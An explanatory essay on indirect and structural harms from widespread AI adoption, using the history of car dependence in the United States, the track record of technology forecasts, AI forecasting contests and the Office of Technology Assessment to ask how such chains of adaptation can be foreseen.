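# Anticipating indirect harms from the widespread use of AI

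## How AI can do harm without misuse or malfunction

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause indirect harm, which comes from how people, firms and institutions adapt to a technology rather than from its misuse or malfunction. Suppose job applicants start writing their applications with a chatbot. Each saves hours and so applies for more jobs. Employers receive more applications than they can read, so they buy software to screen them, and applicants learn what the software favours and write for it. Eventually, a candidate with an unusual career can no longer get an employer to consider them, even if they never used a chatbot.

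Hiring in this example is shared infrastructure, a system that many people depend on at once. Shared infrastructure can be physical, such as the power grid or the supply of computer chips, or institutional, such as hiring, news distribution, or peer review (the checking of scientific papers by other scientists). The back-and-forth between applicants and employers is a chain of adaptation, in which each actor's reasonable response to a change alters the conditions the next actor faces. Second-order effects are the results of those responses, beyond the technology's direct effects. AI may already have started such chains in chip and electricity markets, on the web, and in peer review.

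Much harm to bystanders is direct in this sense. A factory's smoke hurts people who never bought the factory's goods, but it does so without anyone changing their behaviour. If the smoke drives richer families out of the district, and the schools then decline for lack of tax money, that decline is an indirect harm. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) draws on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha to compare algorithmic harm with pollution. Both build up from small contributions, and in both it is hard to prove that a given act caused a given injury. The comparison holds for those two features but is less helpful for finding remedies, because a filter on the chimney stops the smoke, while a chain of adaptation has no single point where the harm can be stopped.

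### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, most discussion of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse means people using AI for bad ends, such as faking a video of a politician. An accident means a system behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal because it directs attention to the last step before the harm, whether that is a person misusing the technology or a system failing. They gave the example of European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but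 any contribution they made to the war required neither misuse nor malfunction.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which focuses on how a technology changes the setting and incentives in which people act. Their article gave rise to the term "structural risk", which means risk from the way a technology reshapes incentives and institutions, as distinct from accident and misuse. Someone worried about misuse wants to stop a malicious user, and someone worried about accidents wants a more careful engineer. The structural perspective applies when changing any one of these people would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that it may be more useful to ask how an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

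Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw AI and the structure around it as influencing each other. They conjectured that if better data processing let one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, even a purely defensive government could feel pressed to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI systems. Their example of structure shaping AI is a real case, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad compared with competitors' cars, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

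Standard classifications of AI risk now include this idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the avalanche argument to define structural harms as those that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls. The paper leaves these harms out of scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar category, "systemic risks", for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, though EU law uses the term in other senses. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) takes the broadest view, arguing that most AI risks have structural underpinnings,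 and treats harmful feedback loops as a separate class. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical model of such a loop: people learn from AI, and AI retrains on what people pass around, so small errors can grow without malice or misuse.

If most risks have structural underpinnings, though, it is unclear what the label "structural" distinguishes. The Uber crash was an accident by any ordinary standard, but it also had structural causes. Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), answered that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk rather than a category of risk. It therefore makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help, but not what share of AI risk is "structural". They kept a looser distinction between AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber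 crash, and "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, such as the nuclear one. In a later comment, the post's author doubted that even this much classification was useful, since things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and it is enough to keep all three in mind.

The AI researcher David Krueger also wanted to drop the older terms "accident" and "misuse". *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) argues that "accident" excuses careless developers, that "misuse" suggests a villain, and that neither fits people who knowingly accept some risk to others for a large gain to themselves. Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" is the term that suggests nobody did anything wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep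 a word for outcomes that a system's designers never intended, though he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover every case. Neither word fits a war between two countries' AI systems that wipes out everyone in the crossfire.

Much of this disagreement is about blame, but the definition of indirect harm depends on mechanism. A harm is indirect if it would not have happened without other people's adaptation. The harm in the Uber case was direct, however structural its causes, because the car struck a pedestrian. The same test can separate the harms in mixed cases. If someone floods the web with AI-written falsehoods, the people who believe them are harmed by misuse. If readers respond by distrusting true reports too, and a later public health campaign fails for that reason, the failure is an indirect harm.

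### How the car became a necessity

The United States adapted to the car through a long chain of changes, and enough time has passed to measure some of them.

Mass production made cars affordable on ordinary incomes. According to *The Necessity of Cars*, a Transfers Magazine article by three urban planners, three-quarters of middle-class households owned a car by 1955, but only a quarter of the poorest tenth did. Buying a car made sense because it put more jobs and shops within reach, and it made more sense as other people bought cars, because more drivers meant more paved roads, petrol stations and mechanics. The planning scholar Melvin Webber called this a network externality, meaning that the value of a car to one person depends on how many other people have one. In the early years, people without cars lost little because most towns still suited walkers and tram passengers.

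Governments responded by building roads. In 1944 Congress ordered a plan for a national highway network to connect cities and industrial centres and to serve defence. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) notes that the act did not mention local commuting. In 1956 the federal government committed to paying 90% of construction costs, which few states had reason to refuse, and the system grew from 341 miles in 1950 to 43,420 in 1990. Many engineers and officials expected it to ease congestion and revive city centres. But the new roads harmed people who lived beside them, whether they drove or not. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) found that freeways slowed the growth of central neighbourhoods, where the nuisance outweighed the better access, and that a major part of the nuisance was the barrier a freeway puts across a district. This harm was direct, like that of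 factory smoke, and the indirect harm came later.

City councils adapted their rules to a public that drove. In *Cutting the Cost of Parking Requirements*, an article in the magazine ACCESS, Shoup (2016) asks readers to imagine that Henry Ford and John D. Rockefeller had hired a consultant to raise demand for cars and gasoline. The consultant would separate housing from jobs and shops, limit density everywhere, and require ample off-street parking at every site. American cities did all of this, and people there now make 87% of their daily trips by car. Yet each rule can be defended on ordinary grounds. For example, if a shop has no parking, its customers fill the neighbours' streets with their cars. Builders pay for the required spaces and recover the money from tenants and shoppers, including those who arrive on foot.

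Families and firms then moved. Between 1950 and 1990 the population of central cities fell by 17%, while metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72%. To estimate how much of this the highways caused, Baum-Snow used a 1947 map of the planned network. The planners had drawn it to link distant cities, so some places got more highways than others for reasons unconnected with local commuting. By comparing these places, he estimated that each new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18%, and that without the interstates central cities would have grown by 8%. For a family the move meant more space for the same commuting time. His figures cover only residents, but shops and employers had reason to follow their customers and staff. People who stayed behind without a car were worse off, because more of what they needed was now too far away to reach on foot or by bus.

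By the end of this chain of events, people almost needed a car to take part in the economy. Between 1960 and 2014, the US poverty rate fell from 24% to 14%, but among households without a car it rose from 42% to 44%. Over the same period, the share of poor households that owned a car rose from just under 60% to just over 80%. Poor households were adapting too, often by buying cars they could hardly afford, and each purchase added to the pressure on households still without one.

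Some of this happens because better-off families buy cars, which leaves the remaining carless households poorer on average even if nobody's prospects have changed. Low income is also itself a reason not to own a car. The three planners therefore looked at New York, the city that had rebuilt itself least for driving. Staten Island shares a city government, a climate and a labour market with Manhattan, but has far more parking and detached houses, and no subway connection. From 1960 to 2014, the median income of carless households fell by 41% on Staten Island and more than doubled in Manhattan. The result held after controlling for many other factors, but the comparison is not a clean experiment, because well-off people who are happy to live without a car increasingly gathered in New York. Carless households elsewhere were not wholly stranded either. HUD (2012), the US housing department, reported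 that 90% of zero-vehicle households in the areas one research team studied could reach public transport. However, access to public transport does not guarantee access to a job, and the planners judge transit a poor substitute for driving in most of the country.

### Why such chains are hard to foresee

Nobody designed America's shift from mass transit to cars. The historian Nicholas Dagen Bloom, interviewed in Common Edge's *Why Mass Transit in America Disappeared*, concludes that America in effect chose the car for a variety of reasons, and that collusion by car companies, which popular histories sometimes blame, was only one of them. An analyst in 1944 who asked every party about its plans would have found a defence road network, some zoning rules and many families who wanted a garden, none of which was harmful on its own.

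The harm to carless households was also slow. Most of the interstate mileage opened after 1960, and the incomes of these households diverged over decades. Such delay contributes to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to know early on, and the technology is hard to change once people know them. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that because structural harms are slow, they leave plenty of time to act in principle. But the history of the car shows that this time is of little use if nobody can tell early on which trend matters.

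Indirect harm can fall on people who don't use the product, and companies can easily overlook them. A firm that studies its customers will learn nothing about people who cannot afford a car. Thomas and Bartolo make the same observation about disinformation, which wears down trust even among people who never use social media. Companies' formal disclosures also tend to omit harms to the wider public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as damage to the supply of news. For example, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, already covered that kind of risk. In the same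 month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet's filings did not mention that kind of harm before or after. The researchers think this is because harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim against the company, so it may never become a cost that investors need to know about. The 2% figure is at best a rough guide to indirect harm, because "social system harms" also include disinformation and surveillance, some of it deliberate.

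The causes are hard to separate even in hindsight. Baum-Snow estimates that highways explain about a third of the decline of central cities relative to their metropolitan areas, so even a perfect forecast of the highways' effects would have missed most of that decline. Other researchers trace part of the movement to the suburbs to racial preferences, crime and the desegregation of schools. The *Expert Assessment* (2025) of AI's systemic environmental risks describes a similar difficulty with impacts that spread through indirect channels, are hard to attribute to any one source and may be irreversible.

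Finally, adaptations become fixed in infrastructure and law. The built environment changes so slowly that the three planners, though not enthusiastic about driving, recommend helping poor households buy cars in the meantime. The proposal is humane and probably right for those households, but it is also another reasonable step in the same series.

The car example was picked in hindsight, and many feared chains of harm never form. People nonetheless use four kinds of method to try to trace them in advance. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely social effects, meant to inform public decisions. Scenario planners work out several different but internally consistent futures and test present decisions against them. In second-order red-teaming, people or AI models play those who will adapt to a system and search for harmful chains. The name comes from the security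 practice of playing the attacker. Formal models of adaptation use mathematics or simulation to predict how people and firms will respond to a system and how those responses will affect the system.

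## What counts as foreseeing a harm, and how often it has been done

Anyone who searches old newspapers for warnings about a technology will find some that now look prophetic. Telling foresight from luck requires a standard chosen before the search begins. A demanding but fair one asks whether the person giving the warning

- named the effect,
- explained the mechanism, meaning who would adapt to what,
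- identified who would bear the harm,
- gave its rough size and date, and
- told someone able to act, early enough for them to do so.

In the hiring example, "AI will ruin recruitment" fails almost every part. A better warning would be that within about five years of applicants taking up chatbots, employers of office staff will receive several times as many applications, buy software to screen them, and stop interviewing many applicants with unusual careers whom they used to consider. A labour ministry could check that prediction and prepare for it. The size only needs to be accurate enough to separate a nuisance from a crisis, and the date to separate a problem for this year's budget from one for the next decade. The mechanism needs more care, because remedies act on it. If an official blamed biased software and ordered audits of it, employers would still have more applications than they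 could read.

Warnings usually meet some of these conditions and miss others, so recording which ones each warning meets is more useful than giving it a single score. A fair test also counts false alarms, since someone who predicted thirty disasters and got one right has shown little foresight.

People who praise a forecast often conflate three claims that need different evidence. A single dated document can show that someone foresaw a harm. Showing that a method would have found it requires reason to think that a competent team, using the method with only the knowledge of the time, would probably have identified the harm. Showing that the warning changed what people did requires evidence about their decisions. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made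 without it, even if the forecast was inaccurate. That is a sensible way to judge whether forecasting is worth the money, but it doesn't measure foresight, because a false alarm can prompt a useful reform and officials can ignore an accurate warning.

### Hindsight and heeded warnings

Hindsight bias is the tendency to find an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending would have seemed without that information. People tended to give an ending a higher probability if he had told them it happened, although most of the endings were false. People can make the same mistake about chains of adaptation. In the history of the American car, each step seems to lead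 to the next partly because historians know the outcome and can select the steps that led to it.

Dated documents give some protection against hindsight when the claim is about what a person foresaw. Testing a method fairly is harder, because a team that tries scenario planning on the highways of 1944 already knows about the suburbs that followed. Using an AI model instead doesn't solve this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have learned the outcomes of past events in training, and that testers cannot rely on the cutoff dates developers report.

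A good warning can also look false because people acted on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of many infections above one half. In the example, distancing always works, and without it infections always spread. No forecast can then be correct, because a forecast of 90% leads to distancing and few infections, while a forecast of 20% leads to no distancing and many infections.

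The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast, for example that infections will be high without distancing and low with it. This forecast is true whatever the officials do. Climate scientists work this way when they project temperatures for several levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues prove that this reliably works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. If frightened people read the forecast and stay at home before the officials decide anything, the forecast also affects infections through their behavior, and the method is no longer guaranteed to work.

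A conditional forecast describes what will happen if people act and what will happen if they don't, but only one of these outcomes can be observed directly. A forecaster whose predicted harm did not occur can therefore always say that people heeded the warning. Evidence for that claim would ideally identify decision-makers who changed course because of the warning and compare them with places or firms that did not change course.

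### Why a likely story is a poor prediction

An analyst might break the hiring example into four links, from applicants adopting chatbots to software shutting out people with unusual careers. If each link has a probability of 0.7 (an invented number) once the links before it have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. The story as a whole probably won't happen, even though every step is likely. Further detail would make it more vivid but less probable. With eight such links, the probability would be about 0.06.

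Now suppose there are ten such chains, in hiring, schools, courts and so on, and that they are independent, meaning that whether one occurs gives no information about the others. The probability that none occurs is 0.76¹⁰, or about 0.06, so the probability that at least one occurs is about 0.94. On average, 2.4 of them occur. An analyst who predicts that at least one will occur is almost certainly right, even though a prediction that names a particular chain will usually be wrong. If the analyst had thought of only three of the ten, the probability that at least one of the other seven occurred would still be about 0.85.

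Real chains are rarely independent. If all ten begin with the same link, the widespread use of chatbots, there is a 0.3 probability that none of them starts. The probability of at least one harm then falls from 0.94 to about 0.69. It would fall to 0.24 if the chains always succeeded or failed together. Shared early links therefore deserve close watching, because evidence about them changes the estimate for every chain.

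Scoring a method fairly requires looking at the whole list of causal chains it produced, including how long and how specific the list was. It would be unfair to reject scenario planning because one scenario failed to happen, and too generous to credit it because one of a hundred did. An analyst can also name a harm that does occur but miss the mechanism that causes it.

### The record of past forecasts

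Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly at best, expertise in the particular field did not improve it, and predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect, since an effect requires both that the technology arrive and that people respond to it as predicted.

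Accuracy varied widely by subject. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, gives Wise's results for 18 areas. The share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% for housing (22 forecasts) to 78% for new materials (18 forecasts), with a median of 45%. The textbook calls this much better than chance, but it is hard to know what chance would mean here, because a random guess about what people will invent would almost never come true, unlike a guess about a coin toss. Wise could score only forecasts that were clear enough to judge, and many old ones are not. His method also can't detect effects that nobody predicted, and for indirect harms, missing an effect may be a bigger failure than predicting one wrongly.

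A forecast can meet every part of the standard and still be wrong. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn published a book on the social effects of aviation for the rest of the century, covering 21 areas of life. Caslon Analytics' *Digital Environment guide* quotes another sociologist, Daniel Bell, marvelling at the book's conclusion that aviation would probably reduce births slightly. The mechanism Ogburn gave was that some families would put off having children to afford a plane, as families had done to afford a car. He also named the effect, who would adapt, the rough size and the period. The forecast failed at its first step because ordinary families never bought planes.

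The best-known study of a single set of forecasts is *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). It assesses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, one of the founders of scenario planning, which listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction". About 45% met that standard. The experts gave high ratings to the forecasts of pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their lowest to those of human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

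Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. That would make them hugely overconfident, though he finds it hard to believe they meant it. Some items would have seemed obvious in 1967 and others wild, and he notes that without a poll of other experts from that year, nobody can say whether 45% was a good result.

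Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were below about 50%. By 1967, he explains, computing already had a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost that forecasters could extend. This is encouraging for predictions about AI systems themselves, but less so for predictions about their effects, because Albright's panel rated forecasts of inventions. A forecaster could have correctly predicted computers in every office without knowing what would happen to typists.

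How far ahead a forecast looks may affect its accuracy less than one might expect. Bryce Space and Technology reviewed old long-term technology forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. It found that forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead were more accurate than uninformed guesses and at least as accurate as the shorter-range forecasts in the collection. However, the reviewers could not develop a model to predict which forecasts would turn out accurate. Such a model would help officials decide which warnings to take seriously.

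Ithiel de Sola Pool came closest to studying effects. His *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) examines who foresaw the telephone's social impact, and how. The better forecasters tended to combine technical knowledge with an analysis of who would pay. In 1878, when most telephones came in pairs on a private line, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors describing a network that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. That same year, according to Caslon Analytics, the chief engineer of the British Post Office said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. He was also thinking about the market, so this approach does not guarantee a good forecast.

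Bell also had an advantage over most people who warn of harm, because his company could build what he had described. Pool studied a single successful invention, which leaves out the confident forecasts about inventions that failed. Even a correct forecast that telephones would be everywhere would not have shown what their social effects would be. Pool observed that the telephone made it easier both to move offices out of the city and to stack them in skyscrapers.

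### What forecasting contests can show

Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems. The organisers write questions with a definite answer and a deadline, and the entrants all give probabilities for the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. A typical question asks how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

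*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened. A 20-point lead therefore means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

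Other contests show similar results. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. On ForecastBench, a set of questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI systems score 68.8 and the typical superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record, scores 68.9. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster who called everything fifty-fifty would score 50, and one who was always certain and always right would score 100. Both scores are therefore closer to guessing than to certainty. The two groups also answered different questions, the people in 2024 and the machines later, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with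 superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes parity only as likely.

Skill at these questions may not carry over to indirect harm. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which limits the conclusions. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work. Somebody also has to think of the question. A contest organiser in 1944 would probably not have thought to ask what would happen over seventy years to the incomes of households without a car.

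Each link in a chain is also a conditional question, such as how many employers will buy screening software if applications triple. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues, most of them from the same institute, have since tested 24 models in simulated worlds, which researchers can rerun a thousand times to learn the true probabilities. In one test, the models read a report on a strategy game between five computer-run civilisations and estimated the chances of later events. The researchers then revealed one fact about what came next and asked for new estimates.

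When the fact made a real difference, the models changed their estimates in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But they often changed them by the wrong amount, and on average the new estimates were no more accurate than the old. None of the models beat a simple base rate from other games, although that baseline drew on games the models had not seen. They also overestimated rare events, and in a city simulation they gave average probabilities of 5 to 30% to events that occurred 1.5% of the time. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available, so the same models might do better at higher settings. If the pattern holds in the real world, AI systems will be more useful for proposing the steps that could lead to a harm than for estimating how much harm will result, and they will raise too many false alarms.

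Preventing a harm requires knowing what an intervention would do, and good forecasting does not guarantee that knowledge. If a shop raises its prices when demand is strong, its records will show high prices alongside high sales. A model could use these records to forecast next week's sales well and still misjudge the effect of a price rise. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) found that when prices responded to demand, more data improved the models' forecasts but not their estimates of what a price change would cause.

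Even the first link can be hard to foresee when the technology is AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. He counts that forecast as a miss. One miss proves little, but he says forecasters underestimate AI progress every year.

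AI forecasters are cheap, which is an advantage for this work. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. Human teams are usually too slow and expensive to work through all the alternatives. An AI system could estimate every link in a hundred causal chains and repeat the estimates each month as evidence arrives.

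### Conditional hazards and the technological horizon

Given this record, some critics doubt that anyone should try to anticipate the ethical problems of new technology. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes and answers their objections. One is that predicting the effects of powerful AI means accepting, and so advertising, the claims of companies that sell it. Another is that speculation about the future takes attention from people whom AI is harming now. Critics also accuse forecasters of technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's social effects from its design, when in practice people keep finding unexpected uses for it. Finally, many predictions have been bad. Lazar's examples include the fears that synthetic media alone would destroy democracy and that recommendation algorithms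 would inevitably shut people into filter bubbles.

Lazar accepts much of the criticism of past predictions but thinks trying to anticipate a technology's effects is unavoidable when the technology is advancing fast, reaches the public soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. He concedes that people dispute how quickly AI research reaches the public. He replies to critics that whether concern for one problem takes attention from another is an empirical matter, which they cannot settle in advance. His main proposal is to stop making overall predictions and instead ask what hazards would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems were released into today's institutions. He uses the term "technological horizon" for the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from present knowledge.

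Lazar's running example is AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users. A few large platform companies dominate the digital economy, so agents released into it would tend to concentrate power further. Lazar presents this as one of several pressures, which designers could counter, and does not predict that power will end up more concentrated. His claim would still be true if people acted on it and prevented the harm, just as a conditional forecast about Covid-19 can still be true if people act to avoid the outcome it describes.

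A cautious claim that some feature makes a harm more likely is hard to refute, because the harm may fail to appear for many reasons. By the standard set out above, such a warning can include an effect, a mechanism and the people at risk, but it usually lacks a size and a date. The method's limited horizon is a more serious problem for indirect harms. Lazar wants to hold the social environment "relatively fixed" to control speculation, but a chain of adaptation consists of changes in that environment. Someone using his method in 1944 might well have foreseen that highways would make it easier to live outside the city. The parking rules, departing shops and reduced bus services would have been harder to foresee, because they came after society had already adapted to the highways. His method is therefore best suited to the first link or two in the chain, and analysts would have to repeat it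 as each link forms.

Lazar cites algorithmic discrimination as an example of successfully anticipating harm. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would disadvantage minorities, proposed ways to reduce the bias, and argued against using systems they could not fix. He says the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of that literature might have feared, and he gives the researchers much of the credit.

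The warnings meet most of the standard. They named the effect, the mechanism and the victims, and they reached the companies and governments concerned. The claim that they reduced the harm is much weaker, because Lazar gives no figures for the harm feared or the harm that occurred. The warnings may have worked, but it is also possible that organisations adopted the systems more slowly than critics assumed, that critics exaggerated the harm, or that much of it went unmeasured because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

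The evidence is better for face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit showing that three companies' products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had cut those errors sharply. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates within the range it had found. The audit therefore probably changed what the three companies did, although the comparison measures the software's errors and not the harm to people.

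The harm in this case was also easier to identify than most indirect harms. The first audit examined software that was already on sale, so it was closer to early detection than to prediction. Discrimination by an algorithm is also usually a direct harm, since the system misjudges a person without anyone else changing their behavior. Researchers can detect it by running the software on a set of faces or job applications. Such a test would not have revealed that applicants were about to send employers several times as many applications.

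## Technology assessment offices

Applicants, employers and software companies can often say how they would respond to a change in hiring. A technology assessment office collects that kind of knowledge for politicians. The US Congress authorised the first one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972, and asked it for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, OTA produced about 750 reports and papers before Congress ended its funding in 1995. It cost about $21 million in its last full year.

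### From request to report

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the office's staff first discussed a possible study informally with a congressional committee. The committee's chairman usually made the formal request, often together with its senior member from the other party. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, then decided whether the study should go ahead. So each study had readers who could legislate and at least some support in both parties.

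These early steps did little to uncover effects that Congress had not already noticed. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review, five staff members examined 18 reports. They classed 13 as attempts to fix a known problem and only five as studies of where a technology might lead. On a scale of 1 to 5, those five averaged 3.1 for explaining the issue and 2.3 for proposing solutions, compared with 4.1 and 3 for the others. The reviewers put little weight on this difference because the sample was small, but suggested that current problems may be easier to understand than future ones. OTA's managers had picked all 18 as examples of good work, so the typical report was probably weaker.

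Once the board approved a study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. For a study of hiring, it might have invited an employers' federation, a trade union, a software company and a civil rights group. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* says that panels met two or three times per study, and that OTA wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get members to agree. Convening the panel is probably the most useful step for tracing a chain of adaptation, because each member knows how their own side would respond and has reason to challenge the others. An employer can say how many applications would make her buy screening software, and the software company can say what the product would look for.

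However, people without an organisation to represent them, such as families who could not afford a car in 1944, were likely to be missing. The 1993 reviewers rated six of the 18 reports poor or only fair at analysing the positions of affected groups.

OTA's staff then did the research, and contractors supplied data, expertise and case studies. Half of the reviewed projects used workshops, about 40% used case studies and about 20% used quantitative analysis. Case studies can reveal indirect effects because they show how people have already adapted to a technology, for example in an industry that adopted it early. When senators complained in 1979 about contracts that ran over time or budget, OTA replied that this was mostly because it had changed what it asked the contractors to do. Such changes are hard to avoid when early findings show which response to the technology to study next.

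Outside experts and interested parties reviewed the drafts, usually in several rounds. A reviewer could point out a missing effect, but by then OTA had spent most of the study's time and money. Richard Sclove, a longtime advocate of public involvement in technology policy, argues in the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that OTA also relied too much on mainstream experts. He quotes a former project director who thought OTA's analysis was often too "safe".

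The final report normally gave Congress several options instead of a recommendation. The law did not forbid recommendations, and seven of the 18 reports contained some, openly or by implication. People will adapt to any option that is adopted, as American cities found when they required shops to provide parking, so each option needs its own search for indirect effects. OTA was weakest at developing and analyzing options. Eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of their options' costs, effectiveness or unintended consequences. The most common ways of developing options were staff brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking".

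The 18 reports took 26 months on average, although OTA's records were poor and the reviewers elsewhere put the average at two years. Slow starts, broad research and rounds of review all added time. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took six months and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took 15, both under experienced directors who already knew the subject. A 1990 report on communication took about three years.

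Sclove doubts that this work found many chains of adaptation. He says OTA made little effort to study how one innovation sets off a cascade of others. In his example, a suburban resident avoids buying a power mower because of the noise, but once several neighbours have bought one, he suffers the noise anyway and might as well have the convenience. OTA also tended to study one technology at a time. Of the 41 studies and reports it published in 1994, Sclove counts only one designed to look at several kinds of technology together in a reasonably comprehensive way. He was promoting a rival network of assessors, and his count does not measure how well OTA traced the effects of a single technology. But the low scores for forward-looking reports in OTA's own review lend his doubt some support.

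### What OTA influenced

Some reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) clearly affected decisions. Sclove writes that OTA could document one study that helped the government save more than $500 million and another that helped save about $85 million. A typical study cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. OTA's reviewers also found several laws that drew on its reports, in some cases five years after publication.

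Government savings don't measure how much indirect harm was prevented, and success stories don't show how often Congress ignored a report. In 1979 the chairman of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw OTA's budget passed on his colleagues' complaint that most of its studies were gathering dust in a warehouse. The 1993 reviewers deliberately left influence out of their ratings. OTA reliably met one part of the standard for a good warning, because its reports reached the committees that had asked for them. It is less certain whether they arrived early enough.

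### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections and began cutting government, including Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for that budget, praised the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but said that other agencies duplicated it. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was already busy answering members' requests. The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Research Service. A Senate committee objected that merging two such different bodies would harm the Research Service, and Congress closed OTA without transferring its functions.

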